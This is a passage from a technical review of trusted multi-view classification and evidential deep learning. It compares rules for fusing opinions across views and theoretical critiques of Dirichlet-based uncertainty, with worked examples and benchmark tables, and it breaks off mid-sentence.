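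In the study by Wang and colleagues, a feature-level method called UVF beat TMC on five of the six datasets and reached 74.7% on Scene15. TMC did better on Handwritten, with 97.2% against 94.7%. Compared with a modern method that mixes the views earlier, TMC therefore still shows the weakness that led Han and colleagues to add a pseudo-view. The newest evidential methods in the two studies reached 82.1% and 82.9% on Scene15, and both include a network that receives the features of all the views together.

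## The case for keeping evidence but changing how views are combined

Most researchers who have extended TMC keep its view networks and the evidence they output, and attribute its failures to the step that merges the opinions. Reduced Dempster's rule gives sensible results when a sample's views support the same class, all the networks output evidence on the same scale, and no view repeats another's information. Real data often violate these conditions, and the proposed fixes differ mainly in which conditions they drop.

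### Averaging the evidence of conflicting views

*Reliable Conflictive Multi-View Learning* (Xu, Si and colleagues, 2024) argues that vacuity should fall when a reliable view joins and rise when an unreliable or conflicting one does. Its example against TMC is two people watching coloured balls come out of a box, one with normal vision and one who cannot tell red from green. When a red ball appears, the first confidently reports red and the second confidently reports green. As long as nobody knows which observer is colour-blind, the two reports deserve equal weight, yet TMC's reduced version of Dempster's rule merges them into an opinion with lower vacuity than either.

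Their method, Evidential Conflictive Multi-view Learning (ECML), merges the opinions of views A and B with a different rule:

bₖ = (bₖᴬ uᴮ + bₖᴮ uᴬ) / (uᴬ + uᴮ)  
u = 2uᴬ uᴮ / (uᴬ + uᴮ).

The rule multiplies each view's belief by the other view's vacuity, so the better-informed view has more influence. It is simpler than it looks. Dividing the first line by the second gives

bₖ / u = ½ (bₖᴬ / uᴬ + bₖᴮ / uᴮ),

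and since the evidence in any opinion is K·bₖ/u, the fused evidence is

eₖ = ½ (eₖᴬ + eₖᴮ).

Averaging opinions in this form is therefore the same as averaging their evidence, which ECML does with an ordinary average-pooling layer.

A third option, cumulative fusion, adds the evidence of the two views. The table compares the three rules for two views with 27 units of evidence each, all of it for one of three classes. Each view alone has a vacuity of 0.1.

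| Rule | Fused evidence, both views support class 1 | Vacuity | Fused evidence, views support classes 1 and 2 | Vacuity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced Dempster's rule | (297, 0, 0) | 0.010 | (27, 27, 0) | 0.053 |
| Cumulative | (54, 0, 0) | 0.053 | (27, 27, 0) | 0.053 |
| Average (ECML) | (27, 0, 0) | 0.100 | (13.5, 13.5, 0) | 0.100 |

With averaging, a second view does not make the model more confident by agreeing with the first, or less confident by contradicting it. Xu and colleagues say they have proved that vacuity increases for conflicting samples, but their Proposition 2 shows only that adding an opinion raises the vacuity if the new opinion's vacuity is higher than the old one's, and lowers it if it is lower. This holds regardless of which classes the opinions support. For the two confident observers of the red ball, ECML would output an opinion with the same vacuity as theirs,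 which avoids TMC's false gain in confidence but does not signal the conflict.

Xu and colleagues extend averaging to more than two views by applying the two-view rule repeatedly. *Multimodal Learning with Uncertainty Quantification based on Discounted Belief Fusion* (Bezirganyan, Sellami and colleagues, 2024) shows that the result then depends on the order of the views. If three views give a class 3, 5 and 10 units of evidence, the rule yields (4 + 10)/2 = 7 in that order and (7.5 + 3)/2 = 5.25 in reverse. In a sequence of six views, the last would have half the total weight and the first two 1/32 each. Adding the evidence of all V views and dividing by V removes this dependence, and gives 6 in the three-view example. A pooling layer that averages all the views at once does this, so the problem affects only implementations that apply the two-view rule step by step.

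ECML does measure conflict, but only during training. Its conflictive degree multiplies the distance between the two sets of mean class probabilities by the confidence of both views:

c = ½ Σₖ |p̂ₖᴬ − p̂ₖᴮ| · (1 − uᴬ)(1 − uᴮ).

For the contradictory pair in the table, the conflict is c = 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.73. It would be zero if either view had no evidence. ECML adds the conflict between all pairs of views to a TMC-style loss and trains on aligned samples, which pushes the view networks towards the same answer. Lu and colleagues, whose own fix is described next, object that if most views are wrong, this term can pull the correct minority towards the wrong answer. A view network can also reduce the term by raising its vacuity, without changing its preferred class.

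On ordinary test data, Xu and colleagues report 76.2% accuracy for ECML on Scene15 against 67.7% for TMC, and attribute the gain to ECML's consistency term. In later reruns by Zhang and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues, the two methods were within about 0.3 points of each other, so much of the original advantage on Scene15 probably came from training differences. But on the face dataset PIE, ECML kept a four-point lead in the rerun by Zhang and colleagues.

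### Discounting views before fusion

If averaging ignores conflict, a natural fix is to weaken the conflicting opinions first. Shafer's theory has an operation for this, called discounting. It multiplies every belief mass by a reliability factor η between 0 and 1 and moves the removed mass to the vacuity:

bₖ′ = η bₖ  
u′ = 1 − η + η u.

Denœux's PET-CT model, described earlier, learns one set of such factors for all patients, while the discounted belief fusion (DBF) of Bezirganyan and colleagues computes them for each sample. In DBF, the agreement between two views is 1 − c, where c is their conflictive degree, and a view's factor η is the product of its agreements with all the other views. DBF then averages the discounted evidence. In the contradictory case above, η is 0.27 for both views and the fused vacuity rises from 0.10 to 0.76. When the views are identical, η is 1 and discounting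 has no effect.

With many views, the product η can shrink quickly. If six views each have a mild conflict of 0.1 with every other, η is 0.9⁵, or 0.59. Bezirganyan and colleagues therefore use a softer agreement, (1 − c^λ)^(1/λ), where λ controls how strict the discounting is. At λ = 3, the six mildly conflicting views keep more than 99% of their belief. But the contradictory pair then gets a vacuity of only 0.24, so the reported uncertainty depends heavily on λ, which the designer picks from validation data or by preference.

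DBF also changes what vacuity means, because discounting converts dissonance into vacuity. A user who sees a vacuity of 0.76 cannot tell whether both sensors were blank or contradicted each other. Bezirganyan and colleagues found that the fusion rule had little effect on accuracy in most of their tests, so the argument for DBF depends on its uncertainty estimates.

Conflict also does not show which view is wrong. *Navigating Conflicting Views* (Lu, Buntine and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the Titanic approaching an iceberg. The captain, who sees only the tip, assigns a belief of 0.85 to "safe", and a polar bear on the surface assigns it 0.75. A dolphin, which sees the mass under the water, assigns 0.90 to "unsafe". Reduced Dempster's rule combines these opinions into a belief of 0.68 in "safe" and 0.31 in "unsafe", with a vacuity of at most 0.01.

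DBF would still wrongly predict "safe" for the ship. The dolphin disagrees with both other views, so it has the lowest η, at 0.11, compared with 0.26 for the captain and 0.33 for the bear. However, the prediction would have a vacuity of 0.77, which might make a cautious navigator slow down.

Lu and colleagues replace this comparison between views with a learned judgement of each one. Every view gets an additional evidential network that outputs an opinion with two options, trust and distrust, for the current sample. The probability of trust, p, then plays the part of η:

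bₖ′ = p bₖ  
u′ = 1 − p Σₖ bₖ.

The reduced Dempster's rule, unchanged, then combines the discounted opinions. Suppose the trust networks had learned that surface views of icebergs are unreliable, and gave the captain and the bear a trust of 0.3 each and the dolphin 0.9. The fused belief would be 0.73 in "unsafe" and 0.15 in "safe", with a vacuity of 0.12. A correct minority can therefore outweigh an incorrect majority, which disagreement-based discounting makes difficult.

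The trust networks learn, in a separate training stage, from whether each view's own prediction was correct. This requires enough mistakes to learn from, and a view network that fits its training data almost perfectly makes few. That may explain why the method's results are uneven. On a set of 1,600 plant leaves from 100 species, Zhang and colleagues measured 42.9% accuracy for the method and 96.1% for TMC. Wang and colleagues, using a similar protocol, measured 98.3% for the method and 87.6% for TMC. The first setup evidently suited the method badly, and neither paper explains the gap.

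### Evidence on different scales

All the rules so far compare evidence from different networks as if one unit meant the same thing in each. Zhang and colleagues deny that it does. They start from a simple result about vacuity. Fix a support pattern r, which gives each class a non-negative number, and let R be the sum of these numbers. Let the evidence be t·r, where t > 0 sets the scale. Then

u(t) = K / (K + tR)  
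du/dt = −KR / (K + tR)² < 0.

Multiplying all the evidence by a larger factor t lowers the vacuity but doesn't change each class's share of the evidence. It also raises the probability of the true class if that class has more than 1/K of the evidence, where K is the number of classes.

With three classes, evidence of (2, 1, 0) has a vacuity of 0.50, while evidence of (20, 10, 0) has the same proportions but a vacuity of 0.09. In TMC, such a difference can decide the prediction. If one network outputs (20, 10, 0) and another outputs (1, 2, 0), reduced Dempster's rule gives combined evidence of (27.7, 18.7, 0), and TMC predicts class 1. If they output (2, 1, 0) and (10, 20, 0) instead, TMC predicts class 2, although each network has the same relative preference as before.

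The theorem concerns the formula and doesn't establish whether trained networks differ in scale. TMC's loss gives a reason to expect that they do. Suppose there are three classes and a network outputs e units of evidence for a training sample's true class and none for the other two. The KL penalty is then zero, and the averaged cross-entropy is 1/(e + 1) + 1/(e + 2), which is 0.174 for e = 10 and 0.020 for e = 100. More evidence always lowers the loss, but by less and less, so the amount a network learns to output depends on its architecture and training as well as on the quality of the input.

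Zhang and colleagues tested this with a toy experiment. When they changed only the depth of a view's network and kept its input features the same, the amount of evidence and the vacuity changed markedly. In trained TMC and ECML models on four datasets, they also found that predictions with the same vacuity had clearly different accuracy in different views. Bezirganyan and colleagues had a similar problem with the output function. Softplus grows so slowly that it produced little evidence and high vacuity in every view, so they switched to a capped exponential.

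The repair that Zhang and colleagues propose is called Trusted Multi-view learning with Unified Routing (TMUR). It separates the networks that produce evidence from the network that decides how much each one counts:

1. A small layer converts each view into a normalised vector of a common length.
2. An "expert" network for each view turns its vector into evidence. One further expert, the collaborative expert, receives all the vectors together, much like ETMC's pseudo-view.
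3. A router combines the vectors through attention, a mechanism that lets each view's vector draw on the others, and outputs one weight πᵢ per expert. The weights sum to 1.
4. The fused evidence is the weighted sum Σᵢ πᵢ eⁱ, from which TMUR computes the class probabilities and vacuity as usual.

A second theorem supports the router. Let w* be the best weights for a sample and s the statistics that the branches report about themselves, such as their evidence and vacuity. Any weighting rule that uses only s has an expected loss above the optimum by at least

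(μ/2) · E[Var(w* | s)],

where μ measures how sharply the loss rises as the weights move away from the best ones. The intuition is that two samples may have identical evidence and vacuity in every view and still need different weights, because the views relate to each other differently. A rule based on s must give both samples the same weights. Zhang and colleagues note that the theorem does not guarantee that a trained router finds the best weights.

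The router does not put evidence on a common scale either. In the example above, with evidence of (20, 10, 0) and (1, 2, 0), equal weights still favor class 1, the first expert's prediction. Class 2 wins only if the first expert's weight falls below 1/11. The router can learn to compensate during training, but the fused evidence and vacuity still depend on the raw scales.

Zhang and colleagues tested the contribution of routing itself by comparing TMUR with three variants that kept the same experts but derived the weights from each branch's own uncertainty. One variant used the raw uncertainty, one calibrated it on held-out data, and one normalised the evidence first. Averaged over six datasets, TMUR was 0.91 points more accurate than the best variant. This gain is real but small next to TMUR's seven-point lead over TMC on Scene15, most of which probably comes from the collaborative expert,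 the normalised features and other training choices.

Another experiment multiplied each view's features by a random factor between 0.05 and 0.99 at test time. TMUR had the highest accuracy in nine of ten settings. On LandUse, a set of aerial photographs of 21 kinds of terrain, TMUR's accuracy was about 64% and 65% in the two settings, compared with 80.5% in the main benchmark. TMC's was 53% and 57%, compared with 61%. If the runs are comparable, TMUR stayed ahead but lost more accuracy than TMC, although it was meant to resist this disturbance.

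Learned weights also carry a risk. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2025 proof by Ding, Ma and Zhang that badly designed dynamic fusion can worsen "modality greediness", the tendency of a multimodal network to rely on one modality and neglect the others. A strong view gets more weight, so its network receives more of the training signal and the weaker networks fall further behind. TMUR counters this with a separate training loss for each expert and a penalty when the average weights in a batch become too concentrated. The penalty is not always used, and Zhang and colleagues set its strength to zero for Scene15 and for a set of BBC news documents.

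### Views that repeat each other

Dempster's rule requires independent views, and Wang and colleagues address the case where views are related. They give the example of a car with two cameras pointing forward and a third that sees a cyclist from another angle. The forward cameras see nearly the same empty road, so a fusion rule counts the evidence for "safe" twice, which may outweigh the third camera's evidence of the cyclist.

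Their method, Correlation-Aware Fusion of Evidence (CAFE), uses the same kind of view experts and collaborative expert as TMUR. It measures how much two view experts i and j complement each other by the difference in their evidence, and turns this into a discount factor:

cᵢⱼ = Σₖ |eₖⁱ − eₖʲ|  
pᵢⱼ = 2cᵢⱼ / (sum of c over all ordered pairs of different experts).

Suppose the three cameras output evidence of (20, 0), (18, 0) and (0, 10) for "safe" and "danger". The factor is 0.03 between the two forward cameras, 0.50 between the first forward camera and the side camera, and 0.47 between the second forward camera and the side camera. CAFE multiplies belief masses by these factors and moves the rest to vacuity, as in Shafer's operation.

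Each view expert then merges the discounted opinions of all the other view experts by averaging their evidence with weights of 1 − u. A forward camera's expert therefore receives almost nothing from the other forward camera and a lot from the side camera. When the three merged results are weighted equally, "danger" gets 0.84 units of evidence and "safe" gets 0.52. Reduced Dempster's rule would give 218 units to "safe" and 10 to "danger".

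In the full model, a small gating network sets the weights for each sample, and the model adds the collaborative expert's evidence to the sum without discounting it. The training loss also includes a penalty Σ rᵢⱼ wᵢ wⱼ over pairs of experts, where wᵢ and wⱼ are the weights and rᵢⱼ is the similarity of the two experts' evidence. This penalty makes the gate less likely to give high weights to two experts with similar evidence at once.

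CAFE and DBF both discount views, but DBF discounts the view that disagrees with the others, since it may be faulty, while CAFE discounts the views that agree, since they may be redundant. CAFE would therefore favour the side camera just as strongly if that camera were broken and confidently wrong. The right choice depends on whether the odd view is well informed or broken, which cannot be determined from the evidence vectors alone.

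CAFE's discount formula also has odd consequences. With two views, the factor is always 1 however similar they are, so CAFE needs at least three views to discount anything. With six views there are 15 pairs, so the average factor is 1/15. Even quite different views then lose most of their belief, while the collaborative expert loses none. The factor depends on raw evidence, so two views that favor the same classes but differ in the scale of their evidence look complementary. Zhang and colleagues identified this last problem.

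Wang and colleagues' own tests are still encouraging. Removing the evidence correction lowered accuracy by 1.9 points on a set of YouTube videos and by 9.2 points on the leaf dataset, though it made no difference on handwritten digits. Adding copies of existing views also reduced CAFE's accuracy much less than that of several older methods. But the feature-level method UVF came within 0.2 points of CAFE on three of the six datasets.

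### Better pseudo-views, class weights and expert knowledge

Other repairs change what goes into the fusion step. Liang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted Multi-View Classification via Evolutionary Multi-View Fusion*, keep reduced Dempster's rule and improve ETMC's pseudo-view. Concatenating every view can hurt when some views are poor. In one of their examples, the pseudo-view reached 61.5% accuracy and the best single view 70.0%. Their method, TEF, searches for a better combination with an evolutionary algorithm:

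- Each candidate is a list of views and of operators, such as addition or multiplication, that combine them.
- The algorithm trains each candidate and measures its accuracy on held-out data.
- It keeps the better candidates and creates new ones by recombining and altering them.

The best candidate becomes the pseudo-view. Because it holds much more information than any single view, it could dominate training, so TEF also appends the pseudo-view's output to the features of each view it uses. This strengthens the weak views but gives them all the same added information, which Dempster's rule then counts several times. CAFE is designed to correct this fault.

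*Structure-Aware Prototype Guided Trusted Multi-View Classification* (Huang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) adjusts the weights by class, because a view may recognise some classes well and others poorly. For each class and view, it averages the features of the training samples into a prototype. A view gets more weight for a class if its prototype resembles those of the other views and if the view has a high belief in that class for the current sample. As in DBF, agreement with the other views counts as a sign of reliability.

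Wang and colleagues describe two further variants. CCML separates the evidence that views share from complementary evidence and fuses the two differently. SAEML adjusts each view's contribution according to the strength of its evidence. Liang et al. (2025), in *Trusted Multi-View Classification with Expert Knowledge Constraints*, build expert knowledge into the features and replace the usual confidence measure with one that accounts for how the evidence is distributed. They tested the method, TMCEK, on three datasets for classifying sleep stages, a task in which doctors need to see why a model chose a stage.

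The rerun by Zhang and colleagues covers many of these methods. The table gives mean accuracy in percent on four of the datasets.

| Method | Scene15 | LandUse | PIE | Leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TMC | 75.76 | 60.95 | 91.32 | 96.13 |
| ETMC | 78.10 | 65.48 | 94.85 | 98.88 |
| ECML | 76.03 | 65.86 | 95.29 | 95.63 |
| Trust discounting (Lu and colleagues) | 68.21 | 19.52 | 95.59 | 42.94 |
| TMCEK | 77.37 | 70.10 | 97.79 | 97.81 |
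| SAEML | 79.67 | 74.05 | 95.88 | 97.75 |
| TEF | 78.00 | 80.48 | 97.65 | 89.69 |
| TMUR | 82.88 | 80.48 | 97.94 | 99.69 |

All six repairs beat TMC on PIE, but three fall below it on at least one other dataset. ECML, which changes the rule and adds the consistency term but leaves the networks alone, stays close to TMC on Scene15 and Leaves. TEF and TMUR make the largest gains, on LandUse, and both include a network that receives several views together. These results weaken the claim that the combination rule is TMC's main fault, at least for accuracy, and point instead to the weakness of late fusion that led Han and colleagues to add a pseudo-view.

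The comparison also somewhat favours the newest methods. Zhang and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both tuned some loss weights separately for each dataset. CAFE's penalty on similar experts, for example, is 200 times stronger on the leaf dataset than on the handwritten digits. Neither group explains how it chose these values, and both describe only a training set and a test set for their main benchmarks.

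### What a learned router gives up

The repairs keep much of TMC. Each view still has its own network with non-negative outputs, those outputs still parameterize a Dirichlet distribution with vacuity K/S, and training still supervises each view or expert separately. Prediction also remains fast. TMUR takes 1.7 milliseconds for a batch of 128 samples, compared with 0.9 for TMC, a negligible difference in most applications.

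The loss has changed more than the papers emphasise. TMUR and CAFE keep the averaged cross-entropy but omit TMC's KL penalty, which discouraged networks from raising the evidence for every class on an ambiguous sample. Low vacuity may therefore mean something different in these models than in TMC, even though the formula is the same.

A router also makes it harder to explain why one view outweighed another. In TMC, a user can trace the reason to the evidence. In the earlier example of a photograph and a caption, the caption had little influence because its network produced only two units of evidence, and anyone can check the fusion arithmetic by hand. This explanation is complete, though it may be wrong because the evidence may be badly scaled. A router's weights show how much each expert counted, but the reason for those weights is inside another neural network.

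Those weights are also a rather poor guide to individual cases. Across four datasets, Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.78 between an expert's average weight and its accuracy, so the router learns which experts are better overall. But for individual samples, the correlation between an expert's weight and whether its prediction was correct was only 0.18. A high weight on a patient's scan would therefore tell a doctor little about whether the prediction from that scan was correct.

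CAFE's weights are even harder to interpret. The gate computes a view's weight from that view's features, but the weight multiplies merged evidence from only the other views. A high weight for the PET scan would mean that the model relied on the other scans.

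## The case that a learned Dirichlet does not measure lack of knowledge

The repairs in the previous section all keep the evidence from each view's network and change how it is used afterwards. Other researchers question the evidence itself. They argue that training a network to output a Dirichlet distribution does not make the distribution represent lack of knowledge about an input, so its vacuity may not measure ignorance. If they are right, changing the fusion rule cannot fix the problem.

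### Evidence as a count of observations

The critics start by noting that, under most definitions, epistemic uncertainty shrinks as data accumulate. If an observer counts each coin toss as one unit of evidence, the vacuity after N tosses is 2/(N + 2), which is 0.17 for 10 tosses and 0.002 for 1,000. This counting also gives the correct Bayesian posterior for an observer who starts with a flat prior.

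A classifier usually sees each training input once, with one label, so it can't count label frequencies for that input. It has to infer from similar inputs how many observations bear on a new one. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, argue that it lacks the data to learn this number. A network can learn the true class probabilities because labels are random draws from them. To learn a distribution over probability vectors in the same way, it would need several vectors drawn for the same input, but each input has only one true vector.

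### Losses that reward certainty

Bengs and colleagues ask whether a loss that compares a Dirichlet distribution with a label can train a network to output its uncertainty. They require that the expected uncertainty fall as the sample grows, and that the distribution collapse onto the true class probabilities with unlimited data.

Without a penalty, the averaged losses that EDL and TMC use fail the first requirement. Suppose a network gives the correct one of two classes a mean probability of 0.7. The averaged cross-entropy is 0.379 for Dirichlet parameters of (7, 3) and 0.359 for (70, 30), and it approaches 0.357 as the parameters grow in the same proportion. Because cross-entropy is convex, spreading the distribution around its mean always raises the loss, so the best distribution is a single point, whatever the sample size. After seven heads in ten tosses, a learner that minimised this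 loss would put all its probability on a heads rate of exactly 0.7.

The usual remedy is a penalty, scaled by λ, on the KL divergence from the flat distribution. Bengs and colleagues claim in two further theorems that the learned distribution does not collapse onto the truth, even with unlimited data, if λ is too large, and that it is a single point from the start if λ is too small. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, found the same mistake in both proofs, which treat the differential entropy of a single point as 0 when it is minus infinity. A single point is infinitely far from the flat distribution in KL divergence, so even a tiny penalty rules it out and the claim about small λ is false. Shen and colleagues show that the claim about large λ is true and holds for every positive λ.

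The simulations in the 2022 paper are also weaker support than they look. Bengs and colleagues simulated between 10 and 100,000 tosses and measured the entropy of the loss-minimising distribution, which is higher when the distribution is more spread out. For λ = 0.1 and a fair coin, it fell from 7.4 bits at 10 tosses to 1.6 bits at 100,000. Most of the values in their table match those of a normal distribution with variance λ/(2N), where N is the number of tosses. For example, both give 4.87 bits at N = 1,000. The simulated uncertainty therefore does shrink with more data, at the rate a statistician would expect. Applying the penalty once to the whole dataset would give this result, but the loss they analyse applies it to every sample.

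The simulations better support a different criticism, that the uncertainty depended on λ and N but hardly on the coin's bias. It was almost the same for a fair coin and for one that lands heads 5% of the time, although the same number of tosses determines the second coin's bias more precisely.

### Honest forecasts and second-order scoring rules

Perhaps a cleverer loss would work. For ordinary probability forecasts, statisticians have losses called proper scoring rules, under which a forecaster minimises the expected loss by reporting the probabilities they believe. Cross-entropy and squared error are both proper. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023), in *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, looked for an equivalent for distributions over probabilities. If a learner's belief is the distribution Q and it reports R, its expected loss is

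E over p from Q, then over y from p, of L(R, y) = Σₖ q̄ₖ L(R, k),

where q̄ is the mean of Q. The belief enters the formula only through its mean.

Jøsang's example compared a fair coin with the possibility of life on some particular planet. An observer who is sure that the coin is fair and one who knows nothing about the planet hold very different beliefs, but both give a positive outcome probability 0.5. Any given report therefore has the same expected loss for both observers, so no loss can make each of them strictly prefer the honest report, as a strictly proper scoring rule for such beliefs would have to do.

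Bengs and colleagues also claim that two broad families of losses are not even proper in the weaker sense, in which an honest report only has to tie for the lowest loss. One family depends on the mean probability of the observed class, and the other assigns lower loss to flatter distributions. They concede that the two families do not cover every loss. The January 2023 version of the paper overstates the claim about the first family. With two classes, the squared error of the mean prediction satisfies their condition for that family but is still proper in the weaker sense, because an honest report minimises it, tied with every other report that has the same mean.

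Shen and colleagues add that the result covers only losses that compare a distribution with labels. A learner could instead compare its distribution with a target distribution obtained some other way, which leads to one of the remedies below. Bengs and colleagues reach the compatible conclusion that learning about epistemic uncertainty has to be Bayesian, with a prior that influences how much uncertainty the learner reports.

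### A reference distribution for epistemic uncertainty

Labels do not reward accurate uncertainty, but this does not establish how much uncertainty a model should report. Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, propose a reference distribution as the standard. It is the distribution of predictions for one input across many ordinary classifiers, each trained on a fresh training set of the same size. It narrows as the training sets grow. It also depends on the chosen network and training procedure, so Jürgens and colleagues do not treat it as the only correct answer.

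They then analyse two ways of building an evidential loss. An inner loss scores the mean prediction of the Dirichlet distribution. An outer loss scores every probability vector and averages the scores, as EDL and TMC do.

- Without a penalty, an inner loss has no unique optimum. Parameters of (2, 2) and (200, 200) give the same mean prediction and so the same loss, although the vacuity is 0.5 in one case and 0.005 in the other.
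- Without a penalty, an outer loss has a single point as an optimum if the network is flexible enough. This extends the 2022 theorem on unpenalised losses to regression, to counts, and to networks that take an input.
- With a KL penalty, for any data source there is some λ and some input at which the learned distribution differs from the reference.

The claim about the penalty leaves open whether a well-chosen λ could match the reference. To support it, Jürgens and colleagues show that penalising certainty is equivalent to fixing the total uncertainty over the training points, which they call an uncertainty budget. λ sets the size of this budget, so the designer determines the amount of uncertainty.

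They tested this on a simple problem with one input feature x between 0 and 0.5, where the probability of a positive label is 0.5 + 0.4 sin(2πx). They approximated the reference by training 100 classifiers on fresh samples of 100, 500 or 1,000 points. The unpenalised outer loss produced bands around the prediction that were far too narrow. A penalty with λ = 0.01 widened them, but they still differed substantially from the reference, especially where there were no data. Values of λ up to 0.5 made little difference.

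In a longer experiment, with 40 runs of 15,000 training epochs on the same data, the parameters under the unpenalised outer loss were still growing at the end. Under the unpenalised inner loss, they varied widely between runs. In practice, then, networks move towards the optima that the theorems describe but may never reach them, in which case the evidence they output depends partly on how long they were trained.

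### The fixed target under a KL penalty

Shen and colleagues identify the distribution that a penalised loss teaches. They show that several evidential methods with different motivations, including posterior networks and belief matching, minimise the same objective up to constants. The averaged cross-entropy with a penalty on the whole Dirichlet distribution is enough to see the result. Let η(x) be the true class probabilities at an input x, and let q be the distribution that the network outputs there. Averaged over the possible labels, the loss is

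E_q[ −Σₖ ηₖ(x) log pₖ ] + λ KL(q ‖ Dir(1)),

where Dir(1) is the flat distribution. The KL divergence is the average of log q(p) under q plus a constant, because the flat density is the same everywhere. Taking λ out as a factor gives

λ · E_q[ log q(p) − Σₖ (ηₖ(x)/λ) log pₖ ] + constant.

The sum is the logarithm of the product of the pₖ raised to the powers ηₖ(x)/λ. Up to scaling, that product is the density of a Dirichlet distribution with parameters 1 + ηₖ(x)/λ, so the loss equals

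λ · KL( q ‖ Dir(1 + η(x)/λ) ) + constant.

A KL divergence is smallest when the two distributions are equal, so the optimal output is Dir(1 + η(x)/λ). This does not depend on the amount of training data.

The class probabilities sum to 1, so the total evidence at the optimum is always 1/λ. With three classes and λ = 0.1, the total evidence is 10, the strength S is 13 and the vacuity is 3/13, or 0.23.

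| True class probabilities | Optimal parameters | S | Vacuity | Mean class probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (11, 1, 1) | 13 | 0.23 | 0.846, 0.077, 0.077 |
| (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | (7, 4, 2) | 13 | 0.23 | 0.538, 0.308, 0.154 |
| (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) | (4.33, 4.33, 4.33) | 13 | 0.23 | 0.333 each |

The vacuity is 0.23 for every input that resembles the training data, regardless of the size of the dataset or how common the input's class is. A Dirichlet built from actual counts of 1,000 relevant observations would have a vacuity of 0.003. The mean probabilities are also pulled towards one third, so the network is underconfident even when the label is certain.

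Changing λ changes the vacuity directly, since u = Kλ/(1 + Kλ). With three classes, u is 0.75 for λ = 1, 0.03 for λ = 0.01 and 0.0003 for λ = 0.0001, the default in Shen and colleagues' experiments. In effect, the network is trained to behave as if it had seen 1/λ labels at each input.

In the coin example, the penalised loss after N tosses gives each side evidence equal to its share of the tosses divided by λ, while a Bayesian observer uses the actual count. The two agree only if λ = 1/N. Bengs and colleagues mention a fix of this kind, letting λ shrink with the sample size, but object that the designer would still be controlling the uncertainty from outside. In a classifier, setting λ = 1/N would also give N units of evidence to every training-like input, even one with very few similar examples.

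The penalty also distorts aleatoric uncertainty, which should depend only on the data. Researchers often measure it as the average entropy of the class probabilities under the Dirichlet distribution. If the label is certain, the true value is zero, but the measured value at the optimum for three classes depends on the training setting λ. It is 0.47 nats (natural-logarithm units of entropy) for λ = 0.1 and 0.10 nats for λ = 0.01.

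The theorem describes the best possible output, given unlimited data and a network flexible enough to reach it. Shen and colleagues found similar behaviour in real networks when they trained evidential classifiers on increasingly large samples. Accuracy improved, but the measured epistemic uncertainty stayed nearly constant. The theorem does not determine what the network outputs far from its training data. Shen and colleagues suggest that evidential methods detect unfamiliar inputs there rather than measure knowledge.

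### How far the result reaches TMC

The theorem does not apply directly to TMC, because its proof assumes that the penalty covers the whole Dirichlet distribution, and Han and colleagues' penalty leaves out the evidence for the true class. Sensoy and colleagues also leave it out, although Shen and colleagues write the EDL loss with the full penalty.

The following derivation for TMC's loss is original, not a published result. It covers one opinion, two classes and λ = 1, the value that TMC reaches during training.

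Suppose first that an input always has the same label. More evidence for that class then always lowers the loss, as in the earlier three-class calculation, so no finite amount of evidence is optimal and the vacuity falls towards zero for as long as training continues. With the full penalty that Shen and colleagues analyse, evidence would stop growing at 1/λ.

Now suppose that a fraction ε of the labels at the input belong to the other class. When one of those labels occurs, the penalty applies to the evidence for the majority class. Let a be the majority class's Dirichlet parameter, and give the minority class no evidence. The expected loss is

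ψ(a + 1) − (1 − ε)ψ(a) − εψ(1) + ε(log a − 1 + 1/a).

This has a minimum near a = 1/(2ε) + 1/4. For the noise levels in the table, giving the minority class any evidence would raise the loss.

| Minority share of labels, ε | Optimal evidence | Vacuity | Mean probability of majority class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no limit | tends to 0 | tends to 1 |
| 0.01 | (49.2, 0) | 0.04 | 0.98 |
| 0.05 | (9.2, 0) | 0.18 | 0.91 |
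| 0.10 | (4.2, 0) | 0.32 | 0.84 |

The sample size is absent here too, so the central objection also applies to TMC. Unlike under the full penalty, the vacuity varies between inputs, but it follows the amount of label noise, which is aleatoric uncertainty and not what vacuity is supposed to measure. A TMC network could assign high vacuity to a class with 10,000 training examples because annotators often disagree about it, and low vacuity to a class with five clean examples.

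In a full TMC model, the view networks are also trained to minimise the loss on the fused opinion, which changes the optimal amounts of evidence. These amounts still do not depend on the sample size, because the expected loss depends only on the data distribution and λ.

In real training, unlike in this calculation, a network usually sees each input with a single label. A network flexible enough to memorise the data can therefore treat every label as certain, and the first row of the table then applies even to noisy data. The evidence it outputs depends on when training stops and on how strongly it links its outputs for similar inputs. More data may change the evidence through these links, but nothing in the loss requires the change to be the right size. This is another reason why views with equal vacuity can differ in accuracy, as Zhang and colleagues found.

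TMUR and CAFE are more exposed to this problem because they omit the KL penalty. Their optimal Dirichlet is concentrated at a single point even when labels are noisy, so evidence can grow without limit on every training input.

High vacuity can also result from a training failure. *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* shows that the gradients of evidential models vanish where the network outputs no evidence, so the network cannot learn from the samples whose predictions most need correction. A vacuity near 1 on a familiar kind of input may therefore mean that training stalled there, even with plenty of examples.

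### Evidence as a heuristic

One reply accepts the theorems but argues that evidential uncertainty is still useful. In *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model*, Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis (2026) built an evidential model of how people click on search results. It gives each item's relevance and each page position a beta distribution, which is a Dirichlet distribution with two outcomes. They prove that a distribution concentrated at a single point is an optimum of their training objective too. They defend the approach by citing Meinert and colleagues, who argue that evidential learning is a heuristic that gives a reasonable but inexact proxy for uncertainty. Nis Meinert also co-authored the critique by Jürgens and colleagues.

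Jürgens and colleagues explain why a heuristic might be enough. Many applications only need to rank inputs, for example to pick the most uncertain 5% for a person to check. The ranking can be good even if every vacuity is wrong by a factor of ten.

The defence is weaker for TMC than for a single-network classifier, because the scale of each network's evidence can decide the fused prediction. A heuristic that ranks inputs correctly within each view can therefore still produce a wrong fused prediction.

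### Evidence from estimated densities

Posterior networks try to restore the link between evidence and counting. They do not output evidence directly. The network turns an input x into a short feature vector f(x), and a separate model estimates how densely the training samples of each class fill the space around it. The Dirichlet parameters are

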